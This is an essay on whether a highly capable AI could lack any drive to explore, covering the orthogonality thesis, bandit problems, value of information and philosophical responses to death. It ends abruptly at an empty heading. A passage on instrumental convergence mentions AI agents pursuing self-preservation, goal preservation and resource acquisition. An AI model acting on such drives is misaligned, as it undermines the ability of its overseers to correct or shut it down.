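# Whether a capable AI could be indifferent to exploring the universe

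## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence research, exploration means acting to get information one does not yet have. A child opening a cupboard is exploring, and so is a space agency sending a probe to Saturn. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would want to explore, or whether an extremely capable one could have no interest in what it has not yet seen.

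Some people hold that a mind that does not care to explore cannot be very intelligent. Others reply that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that this skill does not determine which goals a mind has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second view. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they phrase the first view as a question, asking how something could be truly intelligent if it "refuses to explore and learn."

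Elon Musk has publicly expressed a version of that view. Fortune (2023) reported his opinion, given when he presented his company xAI, that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that understanding the universe takes curiosity. He added that carmakers should probably limit the intelligence of their cars, because a car might get bored. His claim about curiosity concerns an AI that already has the mission of understanding the universe, and he granted that an AI might not keep to that mission. His remark about cars is stronger because it depends on intelligence bringing boredom, whatever the machine is for.

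### Three claims that travel together

Someone who says that intelligent minds explore may mean that a capable mind must explore to learn (the learning claim), that it must enjoy or value discovery for its own sake (the curiosity claim), or that it must want to explore the universe at large (the universe claim). People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

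A machine whose only goal is to deliver the post in an office building would at first have to roll along the corridors, read nameplates and try doors to learn who sits where. Without this exploration, it would deliver very little. If it were given an accurate floor plan at the start, it would skip the exploration and lose nothing it cares about, whereas a person who loves exploring old buildings would miss a pleasure. Once the machine knew the rooms, it would stop looking until a letter came back, and it would never inspect the street outside. The learning claim is true of this machine, but the curiosity and universe claims are false.

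Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked since 1990 on what he calls artificial curiosity, makes a strong form of the universe claim. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he predicted that AIs which invent their own goals will build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and reach the rest of the accessible universe within billions of years. This forecast is about AIs whose designers made them curious, and it gives no reason to expect curiosity in an intelligent machine of some other design.

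Even the learning claim is too broad, because the agent that uses knowledge need not be the one that gathered it. A commenter on Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* gives the example of a kitten, which has to play to learn because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and would need only minor adjustments to suit its own body.

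### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. The machine's final goal is to deliver the post, and reading nameplates is an instrumental goal because it helps the machine do that. From here on, curiosity means wanting to find things out for its own sake, so a curious agent has knowledge as a final goal.

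People use "curiosity" loosely in ordinary speech. Soares distinguishes three things: the pleasure people value for itself, the evolved drive that produces certain behaviour, and the behaviour itself, which is useful for figuring out the world. An effective AI will probably need the behaviour, but Soares argues that we can't infer from this whether it will value discovery as people do.

The usual explanation for why an agent might explore without loving exploration is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do, by its own goals, if it learns something before it acts. Suppose a machine that delivers post has a letter for someone who is equally likely to sit at either end of a corridor, and a wrong guess wastes four minutes. Guessing then wastes two minutes on average. A directory that gives the right end would save those two minutes, so the machine should consult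 it if that takes thirty seconds and should guess if it takes five minutes.

In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that set the terms of this debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the value of information as the expected value of the best decision made with the information minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. This value is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is exactly zero for information that will never affect any decision. Bostrom adds that the model is idealised. Among other things, it assumes that knowledge has no final value. A curious agent violates that assumption, because it will use some of its resources to learn a fact that can never inform its decisions.

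One objection is that nobody could have known in advance how valuable the best discoveries would be. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an odd-looking patch of dirt where a curious person digs and finds treasure, while a calculating machine finds no reason to dig. They reply that the human hunch itself comes from past cases in which digging turned up something valuable. A machine could study those cases, form the general idea of information that turns out useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort for odd patches of dirt when digging is easy. Such a machine does seem possible. They also predict that a superintelligence would most likely work this way, though they say this is not guaranteed.

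An agent can be indifferent to exploring in two ways. It has *final indifference* if it has no wish to explore for its own sake, though it may still explore as a means to something else. It has *complete indifference* if it has no reason to explore, either for its own sake or as a means. The post machine has final indifference from the day someone switches it on. It would come close to complete indifference only if it knew every room and the tenants never moved. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt as an animal that reaches this state. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

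### What counts as intelligence

Much of the everyday quarrel turns on the word "intelligence", and two definitions dominate the technical literature that bears on it.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed and looked for what they shared. They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this definition into a formula. Exploration matters under this definition because an agent that meets many unfamiliar environments will do badly in most of them unless it finds out how they work.

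Learning does not always require exploration. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and may switch to zero or two. The player sees the coins whatever it guesses, so it can learn the bias without ever guessing just to get information. If the rules were changed so that the player saw the coins only after guessing two, it might have to make a guess that looked worse in order to learn which way they were biased. The player explores in the strict sense only in this second version.

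Legg and Hutter say that consciousness, emotion and creativity count under this definition only to the extent that they measurably affect performance, though they expect creativity to matter and allow that emotion might. A love of discovery could therefore raise an agent's score by leading it to find out more, but calculation without any such feeling would raise the score just as much if it led the agent to find out the same things.

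They also consider an agent with no goal, or with no desire to use its intelligence on the world. They say such an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their definition therefore cannot measure the intelligence of a mind that sees no point in doing anything, but that does not prove such a mind is impossible.

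The other definition comes from François Chollet, who in 2019 proposed treating intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under this definition, an agent needs to explore, but exploring more than necessary makes it less efficient. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation Chollet co-founded, lists exploration among the four components of intelligence that its interactive puzzles test. Every action counts against the agent, so one that kept exploring for pleasure after it had understood a puzzle would score lower. The paper also lists goal-setting as a component and links it to the agent's "own intrinsic drive", which sounds more like the everyday view. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of human-level AI, finds that Chollet's underlying definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

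If intelligence is defined to include curiosity, the everyday view becomes true by definition, but it gives no information about what an incurious machine could do. In his draft *General purpose intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests testing such claims by replacing "rational being" with "efficient algorithm". He writes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings would share a morality, but it seems ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. The claim that every intelligent being must delight in discovery similarly seems less plausible when it is made about every superefficient algorithm.

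### Bostrom's two theses

The standard formulation of the second side of the debate is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. An extremely capable machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to compute digits of pi. Bostrom concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence will have "scientific curiosity" or any other value that people associate with wisdom.

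Bostrom's thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he leaves aside whether a fully rational being would want something better than counting sand grains. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom also allows some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals people are likely to build into machines or how hard it would be to install a chosen one.

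Much of the disagreement is about that last caveat. Another commenter on Soares's essay feels strongly that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default, because a system that is not yet clever enough to plan its explorations needs something to start it exploring. This could be true without contradicting the orthogonality thesis.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, attacks the thesis more directly. He argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from human text, and that these values let them focus on what is relevant. Without values, an intelligence would run into the frame problem, in which possibilities multiply too fast for any physical computer to sort through them all. His premise about the text is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. A swindler knows what his victims value and uses that knowledge for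 his own ends, and a machine might do the same. The argument doesn't support the everyday view of exploration either, because Heylighen also holds that language models have no autonomous goals and take theirs from the user, so on his account they would have no wish of their own to explore anything.

Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, supports the opposite view. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's technology, gaining resources, and improving one's thinking, which involves acquiring many kinds of information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the idea, for the case of power, as a "default tendency" across most possible final goals, at least among agents that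 are good at choosing means.

So a mind with no love of discovery may well explore a great deal. In principle, it could even want to explore the universe as a means to some other goal. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from space, once technology made this easy, to compute better plans or build stronger defences.

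The convergence has limits, and Bostrom describes several that apply to seeking information. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If learning takes time or storage, an agent may prefer to know less. Some agents may want to stay ignorant of certain facts, and some may benefit from ignorance when dealing with others.

### Goals that intelligence rules out

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the published version of his defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, might start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes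 twenty years to consult. He defends a restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

He points out that denying this means saying that there is some goal for which no efficient algorithm could exist, and that a determined society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one. The curiosity claim is stronger, because it requires the same to be true of every goal that leaves out discovery, including delivering post.

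The goal "never learn anything" belongs with Armstrong's exceptions, although it does not mention intelligence. An agent that means to keep out all new information has to watch for it, and watching is a way of learning, so its safest plan is to shut off its senses or itself. Pursuing the goal means avoiding what Chollet's definition of intelligence measures. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent that stuck to the goal could count on success only in environments it already understood. An engineer might install the goal in a finished and knowledgeable machine, so great intelligence and this goal could coexist for a moment, which is about as much as Armstrong allows for an agent that wants to be stupid.

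A mind can have the goal of never learning one particular thing and still be highly intelligent. A reader who avoids hearing how a novel ends may be as clever as anyone, and may need some cleverness to avoid it. The post machine has no goal of either gaining or avoiding knowledge, and it learns whatever the next delivery requires. Armstrong's exception applies to a mind that shuns all learning, not to one that is merely indifferent to it.

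## A choice between a known and an unknown lever

Computer scientists often study exploration with an imaginary row of levers that pay out when pulled, a problem they call a multi-armed bandit, after an old name for slot machines. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. In their version, there isn't time to pull every lever, so the best strategy is to try some of them first and then stay with one. With only two levers, we can work out the whole problem by hand for an agent that has no curiosity.

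The known lever gives 0.5 points on every pull. The unknown lever has a 0.3 chance of being good, which means it gives 1 point on every pull. Otherwise it is bad and always gives nothing. The agent knows all this, but not whether the unknown lever is good or bad, and its only goal is to get points. The first pull of the unknown lever gives 0.3 points on average, so an agent that considered only its next pull would always choose the known lever.

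But a single pull shows which kind of lever it is. Suppose the agent has T pulls, tries the unknown lever once, and then keeps whichever lever is better. The first pull brings 0.3 on average. Each later pull brings 1 if the unknown lever was good and 0.5 if it was bad, which averages 0.65. The average total is 0.3 + 0.65(T − 1), or 0.65T − 0.35. An agent that never tries the unknown lever gets 0.5T.

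| Pulls (T) | Never trying | Trying once, then keeping the better lever | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |

Trying the unknown lever is worthwhile if the agent has at least three pulls. It gives up 0.2 points on the first pull and expects to gain an extra 0.15 on each later one, so it needs two later pulls to come out ahead. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) works out the general case, treating information as an asset that pays a dividend.

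These are averages. The agent is right to try the unknown lever, even though doing so will probably leave it slightly worse off. With ten pulls, it has a 70% chance of finishing with 4.5 points instead of 5, and a 30% chance of finishing with 10.

If the agent is going to try the unknown lever, it should do so at once, because each pull of the known lever beforehand reduces the expected gain by 0.15. If someone installs the unknown lever when the agent has only two pulls left, the agent should not try it, even though it would have done so earlier with the same goal.

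### When the end is uncertain

Few agents know how many pulls they have left. Suppose instead that after each pull the agent has a chance s of surviving to the next one, so it expects 1/(1 − s) pulls in all. Both totals above are linear in T, so we can replace T with this expected number. The break-even point is 7/3 pulls, and the agent expects more than that when s is above 4/7, or about 57%.

Designers of learning programs often include a number like s without thinking of death. They call it a discount factor, and it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a discount factor is equivalent to a constant, known chance that the task will continue for another step. A higher chance of ending therefore makes the agent more short-sighted.

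In this version of the example, the agent is certain to die eventually. If s is 0.9, it has about one chance in 200 of reaching a 51st pull. It still expects ten pulls on average, so trying the unknown lever gains it an expected 1.15 points, the same as if it were guaranteed ten pulls. Even an agent with a 40% chance of dying after every pull does slightly better by trying the unknown lever, with an expected 1.275 points against 1.25. Exploring stops being worthwhile only when the agent expects too few pulls for a possible discovery to make up for the points it risks losing by trying.

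The objection that exploring is pointless because everything ends gives the agent no reason to prefer the known lever. Applied to the levers, it assumes that points collected before the end are worth nothing, and in that case the agent would have no reason to pull either one.

### Costs, finished learning and having enough

If trying the unknown lever loses the agent an extra point, trying it breaks even at nine expected pulls instead of 7/3, and the chance of survival needed rises from 4/7 to 8/9. A long enough life makes up for any fixed loss of this kind, but it may not make up for a risk of death, because an agent with longer to live loses more by dying. If the first pull of the unknown lever had more than about a 23% chance of killing the agent, trying it would be a mistake however many pulls the agent could otherwise expect.

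Exploration also stops when there is nothing left to learn. In the basic example, this happens after one pull, whether the agent has three pulls or three billion. Pulling a bad lever again would lose the agent half a point without informing any decision.

Learning takes longer if even a good lever sometimes pays nothing. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes the solution that Bradt and colleagues found in 1956 for one unknown lever and one known one. The agent computes an index from the number of pulls remaining and its current beliefs about the unknown lever. It pulls that lever for as long as the index is higher than the known lever's pay, then switches to the known lever for good, because it learns nothing new from pulling the known lever. So after early bad luck, a perfectly rational agent may permanently abandon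 the better lever.

An agent may also have enough already. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimising. Suppose an agent gains nothing from points above 0.5 per pull, which the known lever already gives it. Trying the unknown lever would bring a 70% chance of losing half a point and no chance of a gain, so never trying it is better by 0.35 points on average, whatever T is.

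This satisficer is completely indifferent to exploring the unknown lever, yet its preferences are consistent and it can calculate as well as any other agent. A longer life would not change its choice, and neither would greater intelligence, since its calculation is already correct.

The satisficer's indifference depends on what the known lever pays. If it paid only 0.4, the same satisficer would try the unknown lever whenever it had ten or more pulls. To stay indifferent, it also has to be sure that the known lever pays what it seems to pay. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) reports simulations of levers with noisy payouts. An agent that insisted on being certain its lever was good enough had to keep learning, while one that accepted a high enough probability needed only a finite amount of exploration before it settled.

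An agent that insists on certainty may never stop checking its work. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book on the subject, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always find something more valuable to do than stop, because it might have miscounted. Such an agent could ignore the unknown lever and keep checking the known one forever.

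Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of satisficer in his essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One, like the agent in the lever example, gains nothing from results above a certain level, and Armstrong regards it as a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. The other accepts any plan whose *expected* result reaches a target. If its target is 0.5 points per pull and it has ten pulls, both plans qualify, since trying the unknown lever averages 0.615. Its goal doesn't determine which plan it will choose, so it may or may not explore.

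Armstrong argues that this second kind may turn itself into a maximiser, and a commenter on his essay gives an example. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she goes home with eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine and then, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and could expect nine. She therefore has a reason to turn herself into a maximiser, which would explore wherever it expected to gain more paperclips by doing so. An agent that gains nothing from a tenth paperclip would have no such reason, because it would value ten paperclips the same as nine. Sally would have no such reason either if she already expected at least nine, so the argument casts doubt on the indifference of satisficers that expect to fall short of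 their target.

### Information that costs nothing

So far the agent could learn about the unknown lever only by pulling it. Suppose a technician offers to look inside and report honestly which kind of lever it is, without using up a pull. An agent that accepts will average 0.65 points on every pull, including the first. Even an agent with only one pull left gains 0.15 points. When few pulls remain, it may not be worth using one to get information, but the agent still has reason to accept information that doesn't require a pull.

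The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. A rational agent expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before deciding as by deciding at once, and strictly better if there is any chance the observation will affect its decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

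Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, comparing a maximum of sums with a sum of maxima. An agent that decides now has to choose one act to cover every possible finding, while an agent that looks first can choose the best act for each finding, even if that is the same act every time. With the levers, deciding now gives an expected value of 0.5, the larger of 0.3 and 0.5. Looking first gives the larger of 1 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, and the larger of 0 and 0.5 with probability 0.7, for an expected value of 0.65.

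The result is false when stated without conditions, as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that "free" has to mean that the agent loses nothing it cares about by looking, including time and other opportunities. Looking must also leave the thing observed unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. Finally, the agent must expect to draw the right conclusion from what it sees and then to act on it. For example, a prisoner has no reason to look if his captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

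Good also assumed a standard theory of choice. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under a rival, evidential decision theory, which ranks acts partly by what they are evidence for. His example starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 in plain view. An experimenter whose predictions are fairly reliable has put $1 million in the box only if she predicted that the player would take it alone. An evidential player takes the box alone, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. But the player would refuse a free peek inside the box before choosing, because after peeking they would take the $1,000 as well, whatever they saw, and taking it is a sign that the box is empty.

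Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample that requires only imprecise eyesight. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring numbers with the true one in the middle, but the observer can't tell which three they are. One bet pays a dollar if the number is odd, another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand points at an even number, the observer buys the bet on odd and also loses. An observer who knows this beforehand should therefore refuse to look.

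The observer could work out the middle number if people could always tell what their evidence is, but Ahmed and Salow think it is far from obvious that they can. Their case is a problem for the claim that free information can never hurt, but it has little bearing on an agent that gets a plain report about a lever.

Good's theorem holds whatever the agent wants, but it doesn't imply that every rational agent will seek information. The technician's report is worth exactly zero to the satisficer whose known lever reliably yields 0.5.

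### The Gittins index

With several unknown levers, the agent has to decide which one to try as well as whether to try any. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins found a way to do this by giving each lever a single number, called its index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. If the only alternative to an uncertain lever is one that pays a fixed, known amount, the agent should try the uncertain lever when that amount is tiny but not when it is huge. The uncertain lever's index is the amount in between at which both choices are equally good. The agent works out each lever's index separately and pulls the lever with the highest one.

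In the example, Tannira and Bettencourt's formula for the unknown lever's index reduces to 0.3/(1 − 0.7s), where s is the chance of surviving each pull. For an agent that is sure to die after one pull, the index is 0.3, the lever's average pay. It reaches 0.5 when s is 4/7 and 0.81 when s is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as survival becomes certain. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving each pull should therefore leave a lever that reliably pays 0.8 to try one that is probably worthless. The amount by which the index exceeds 0.3 is the value of information, expressed as a payment per pull.

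The index sometimes ranks an unlikely prize above a likelier one. Scully and Terenin describe an agent that can open boxes for 1 point each and may finally keep the contents of just one. An open box already holds 10 points. The first closed box has an even chance of holding 14 points, and the second has a one-in-five chance of holding 18. Otherwise, each is empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the first, which improves its expected result by 1 point, against 0.6 for the second. But the first box has an index of 12 and the second an index of 13, so an agent that may open both should begin with the second, since it can still open the first if the second is empty. This order gives an expected 11.4 points, and the reverse order gives 11.3. If the open box had held 13.5 points, the agent should have left both of the others closed.

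Gittins's rule is optimal only under fairly special conditions. Lattimore notes that, for levers, it is optimal in general only if the value of a reward shrinks by a constant factor with each pull, as it does when the chance of surviving to the next pull is constant. The rule can be slightly wrong when the number of pulls is fixed and several levers are unknown, and it can also fail when one option carries information about another. Scully and Terenin call the optimality result "rather fragile", but they find that the rule often performs well even when it isn't optimal.

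### Discoveries that nobody can list

The agent in these examples knows every possible outcome from the start. It knows that the unknown lever yields either 1 or 0, and the odds of each. Scully and Terenin's agent likewise knows the possible contents of every box and their probabilities, and learns only which possibility is real.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon doubted that real people and firms know their surroundings so thoroughly. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective where they are not.

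Skyrms partly extends Good's theorem to such cases. The agent doesn't have to know what kind of observation is coming, as long as it trusts the coming change in its beliefs, meaning that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to hold afterwards. But the agent still needs a list of the possible states of the world and of the acts open to it. If pulling the unknown lever opened a door to a room full of other levers, the agent would have new acts to choose from that its calculation didn't include.

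Applied to the levers, Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the odd patch of dirt amounts to adding the expected value of surprises to the calculation. Suppose old records show that one unknown lever in a hundred released something unforeseen worth 50 points. This adds half a point to the expected value of the first pull, so even an agent with one pull left should try the unknown lever. If the records showed one such lever in ten thousand, surprises would add only 0.005 points, and the agent should stay with the known lever. The calculation doesn't determine which rate to use, and an agent in a place unlike any on record has no good basis for choosing one.

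## People who know they will die and still pursue goals

The lever calculation shows that an agent certain to die can still gain by exploring, provided it wants the points. Someone who thinks an AI would find nothing worth doing doubts that it would want them. They usually argue that the agent, whatever it builds, and eventually every place where anything could be built will end, and that there is no reason to pursue a goal if all the results will disappear. On this view, a sufficiently clear-sighted AI would notice this and do nothing. It would not explore either, because information is useless to an agent with no decisions to make.

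People are the usual counterexample to the claim that any mind which knows everything ends will give up its goals. They know they will die, and they still go to work, fall in love and learn new languages at seventy. The argument for indifference relies on this claim, which one counterexample is enough to refute because it covers every mind.

Believers in heaven are poor counterexamples, since they don't think everything ends. But in *The Afterlife*, the two lectures that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) observes that people who expect no life after death also take up projects, form close relationships and care a great deal about how these turn out.

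The reply does not show that every mind would go on pursuing goals. Leo Tolstoy, already a famous novelist, asked himself whether his life had any purpose that death would not destroy. He found none, hid a rope and stopped going shooting for fear that he would kill himself. He later recovered through religious faith. Tolstoy and his neighbours knew the same facts about death but reacted in opposite ways, so something else about a mind has to explain whether it goes on.

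A defender of the original argument could reply that people may keep pursuing goals only because they reason badly about death or avoid thinking about it.

### Whether going on is a mistake

In his 1971 essay "The Absurd", the philosopher Thomas Nagel responds to the common claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that if this is true, then by the same token nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He adds that if it isn't enough for something to matter today, it is hard to see how its also mattering in a million years could help. He argues that living forever wouldn't help either, because a life that is absurd for seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted for eternity.

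LSE's *Week 20*, a set of seminar questions on the essay, notes that Nagel dismisses these reasons very quickly and that Tolstoy and Camus found them compelling. An objector could say that Nagel has only shown that the present and the distant future are on a par, and that perhaps nothing matters at either time. That position is consistent, but it needs a reason other than the fact that everything ends, and that reason would apply just as well to a universe that lasted forever.

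Nagel also replies to the complaint that every reason depends on a further one, so death leaves the whole series without a final justification. On this view, a person works to earn money, earns money to buy food, and eats to stay alive, but staying alive needs a reason too. Nagel answers that chains of justification often end within life. Taking an aspirin for a headache needs no further purpose to be reasonable, and neither does pulling a child's hand away from a hot stove. If every reason needed another behind it, no reason could be complete, even if life were endless.

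Nagel thinks human life is absurd because people take their own concerns seriously but can also step back and see them as arbitrary. He doesn't think death is what makes it absurd. A mouse's life isn't absurd, in his view, because a mouse can't step back. A highly intelligent AI presumably could, so it might come to see its own goals as arbitrary too. This would give it no reason to stop pursuing them, because if nothing matters, then that fact doesn't matter either, and there is no more reason to sit still than to carry on. Nagel recommends returning to one's ordinary concerns with some irony.

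Albert Camus had given a more dramatic answer in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). For him the absurd is a conflict between the human demand for meaning and a world that offers none. He rejects both suicide and religious faith as ways of escaping this conflict. His hero is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a mountain forever, though it rolls back down each time. Sisyphus knows that his work will come to nothing, scorns the gods, and goes back down to the rock. Camus concludes that we must imagine him happy.

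Nagel thought this defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. Camus's answer also requires pride and a capacity for scorn, which some minds may lack, whereas Nagel's requires only that the mind wants something, such as an end to a headache. Neither answer would give a mind that wanted nothing to begin with much reason to pursue goals.

### Whether people look away

Psychologists have studied the other suspicion, that people keep their goals by not facing death. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that much of culture exists to hold off the fear of dying. In the 1980s, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed this idea into terror management theory. They proposed that people cope with knowing they will die by believing in something that outlasts them, such as a religion or a nation, and by trying to live up to its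 standards. If they are right, the human counterexample is weaker than it looks, because people might keep pursuing goals only while a comforting belief protects them. A mind without such a belief might not pursue them.

Experimenters usually test the theory with a short writing task. Zarzeczna and Preston, for example, asked nonreligious people in Britain and the United States to describe the emotions they felt when thinking about their own death. In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and his colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. The students then rated two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly, as the theory predicts.

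In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 4, a large attempt to repeat that experiment. Seventeen laboratories took part, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. The reminder of death had no detectable effect, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory had objected to an earlier version of the results, saying that several laboratories had tested too few people and that the effect appeared in the advised laboratories once they removed those sites. The dispute concerns one of several hundred experiments on the theory, so it can't settle whether the theory is true.

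Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence that people's goals depend on denying death. It would have shown that people defend their country more warmly after thinking about death. To show that people need this response to keep pursuing their goals, researchers would have to find people who lack it and see whether they stop.

People who are dying come closer to that test, since they can hardly avoid the subject. *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant* gives a psychotherapist's first-hand account of working with people who had terminal cancer. Some of them found a great deal of meaning in their last months, often in preparing their families for their death or in helping other patients. A reader with terminal cancer replied that the diagnosis had not caused depression. This reader made no long-term investments but thought it always worthwhile to stay as healthy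 as possible, because good health directly improves the quality of life. These are anecdotes, and the therapist says only that some patients reacted this way, but they are enough for a counterexample.

### An asteroid thirty days later

Scheffler's lectures raise a more serious difficulty for the comparison with people. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Although this *doomsday scenario* wouldn't shorten their own lives, Scheffler thinks most people would feel profound dismay and lose interest in much of what they now do.

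Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value would come from preventing suffering for a long time afterwards. Researchers cheerfully work on one even though they expect to die before it is found. If they knew that everyone else would die soon after them, many would see little reason to continue. Much work in science, politics and engineering is similar. He adds projects that depend on an imagined future audience and projects meant to keep a tradition or a community going.

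Part of the dismay would come from knowing that one's friends and children will die early. To exclude that cause, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no one will come after them. In the novel, people lose interest even in pleasures that have nothing to do with the future, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that apathy would spread widely in this *infertility scenario*.

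Scheffler concludes that many human activities depend on what he calls the afterlife, meaning that other people live on after we die. Without it, people would still want relief from severe pain. He also expects friendship to remain considerably important, though he finds the effects on it difficult to predict. A Monopoly player would still have the same reason to put a hotel on a square, a move that never mattered outside the game.

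Scheffler says it isn't obvious whether historians and theoretical physicists would carry on in a world about to end. He sees some appeal in the view that their work would be just as valuable then, even if people lost confidence in it. He also sees some appeal in the view that losing confidence would teach them something about what the work had been worth. Curiosity might survive better than research done for its results, since a person who wants to understand quantum mechanics for its own sake can succeed without any successors. But Scheffler suspects that even the satisfaction of understanding may rest on a sense of belonging to a continuing history.

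If he is right, the simple comparison is much weaker. The original argument was about a mind that foresees everything ending. The people in the reply face their own deaths, and most of them assume that their children, their profession and the rest of humanity will outlast them. Their calm is much better evidence about minds that expect what they care about to continue than about minds that expect it to end.

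People also know that humanity will end some day. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. A doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, notes that the sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years and that this isn't stopping him from writing his article. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote, and that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his own death.

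Scheffler isn't sure that people have a reason for treating the two cases so differently. He suspects they don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters. If he is right, the original argument could still hold, because a mind that could grasp billions of years might share Alvy's gloom.

But a simpler explanation doesn't depend on a failure to grasp large numbers. An asteroid next century would kill, or prevent the birth of, nearly everyone a cure for cancer could help. The death of the sun would affect almost none of them, because a cure found fifty years from now could be used for billions of years before then. Someone who cares about the patients therefore has good reason to react to the asteroid and ignore the sun. Only someone who thinks temporary benefits are worthless would treat the two alike, and Nagel argues against that assumption.

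The same explanation covers much of the doomsday scenario. A cancer researcher who stops work because of the asteroid still wants fewer people to suffer, but her research no longer serves that goal, so she might switch to caring for the dying. Scheffler accepts that giving up an unachievable project is ordinary good sense. He is surprised that people so willingly take on projects that only others will live to see completed. The apathy James describes would go further, since people would stop wanting things they could still have.

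### Replies to Scheffler

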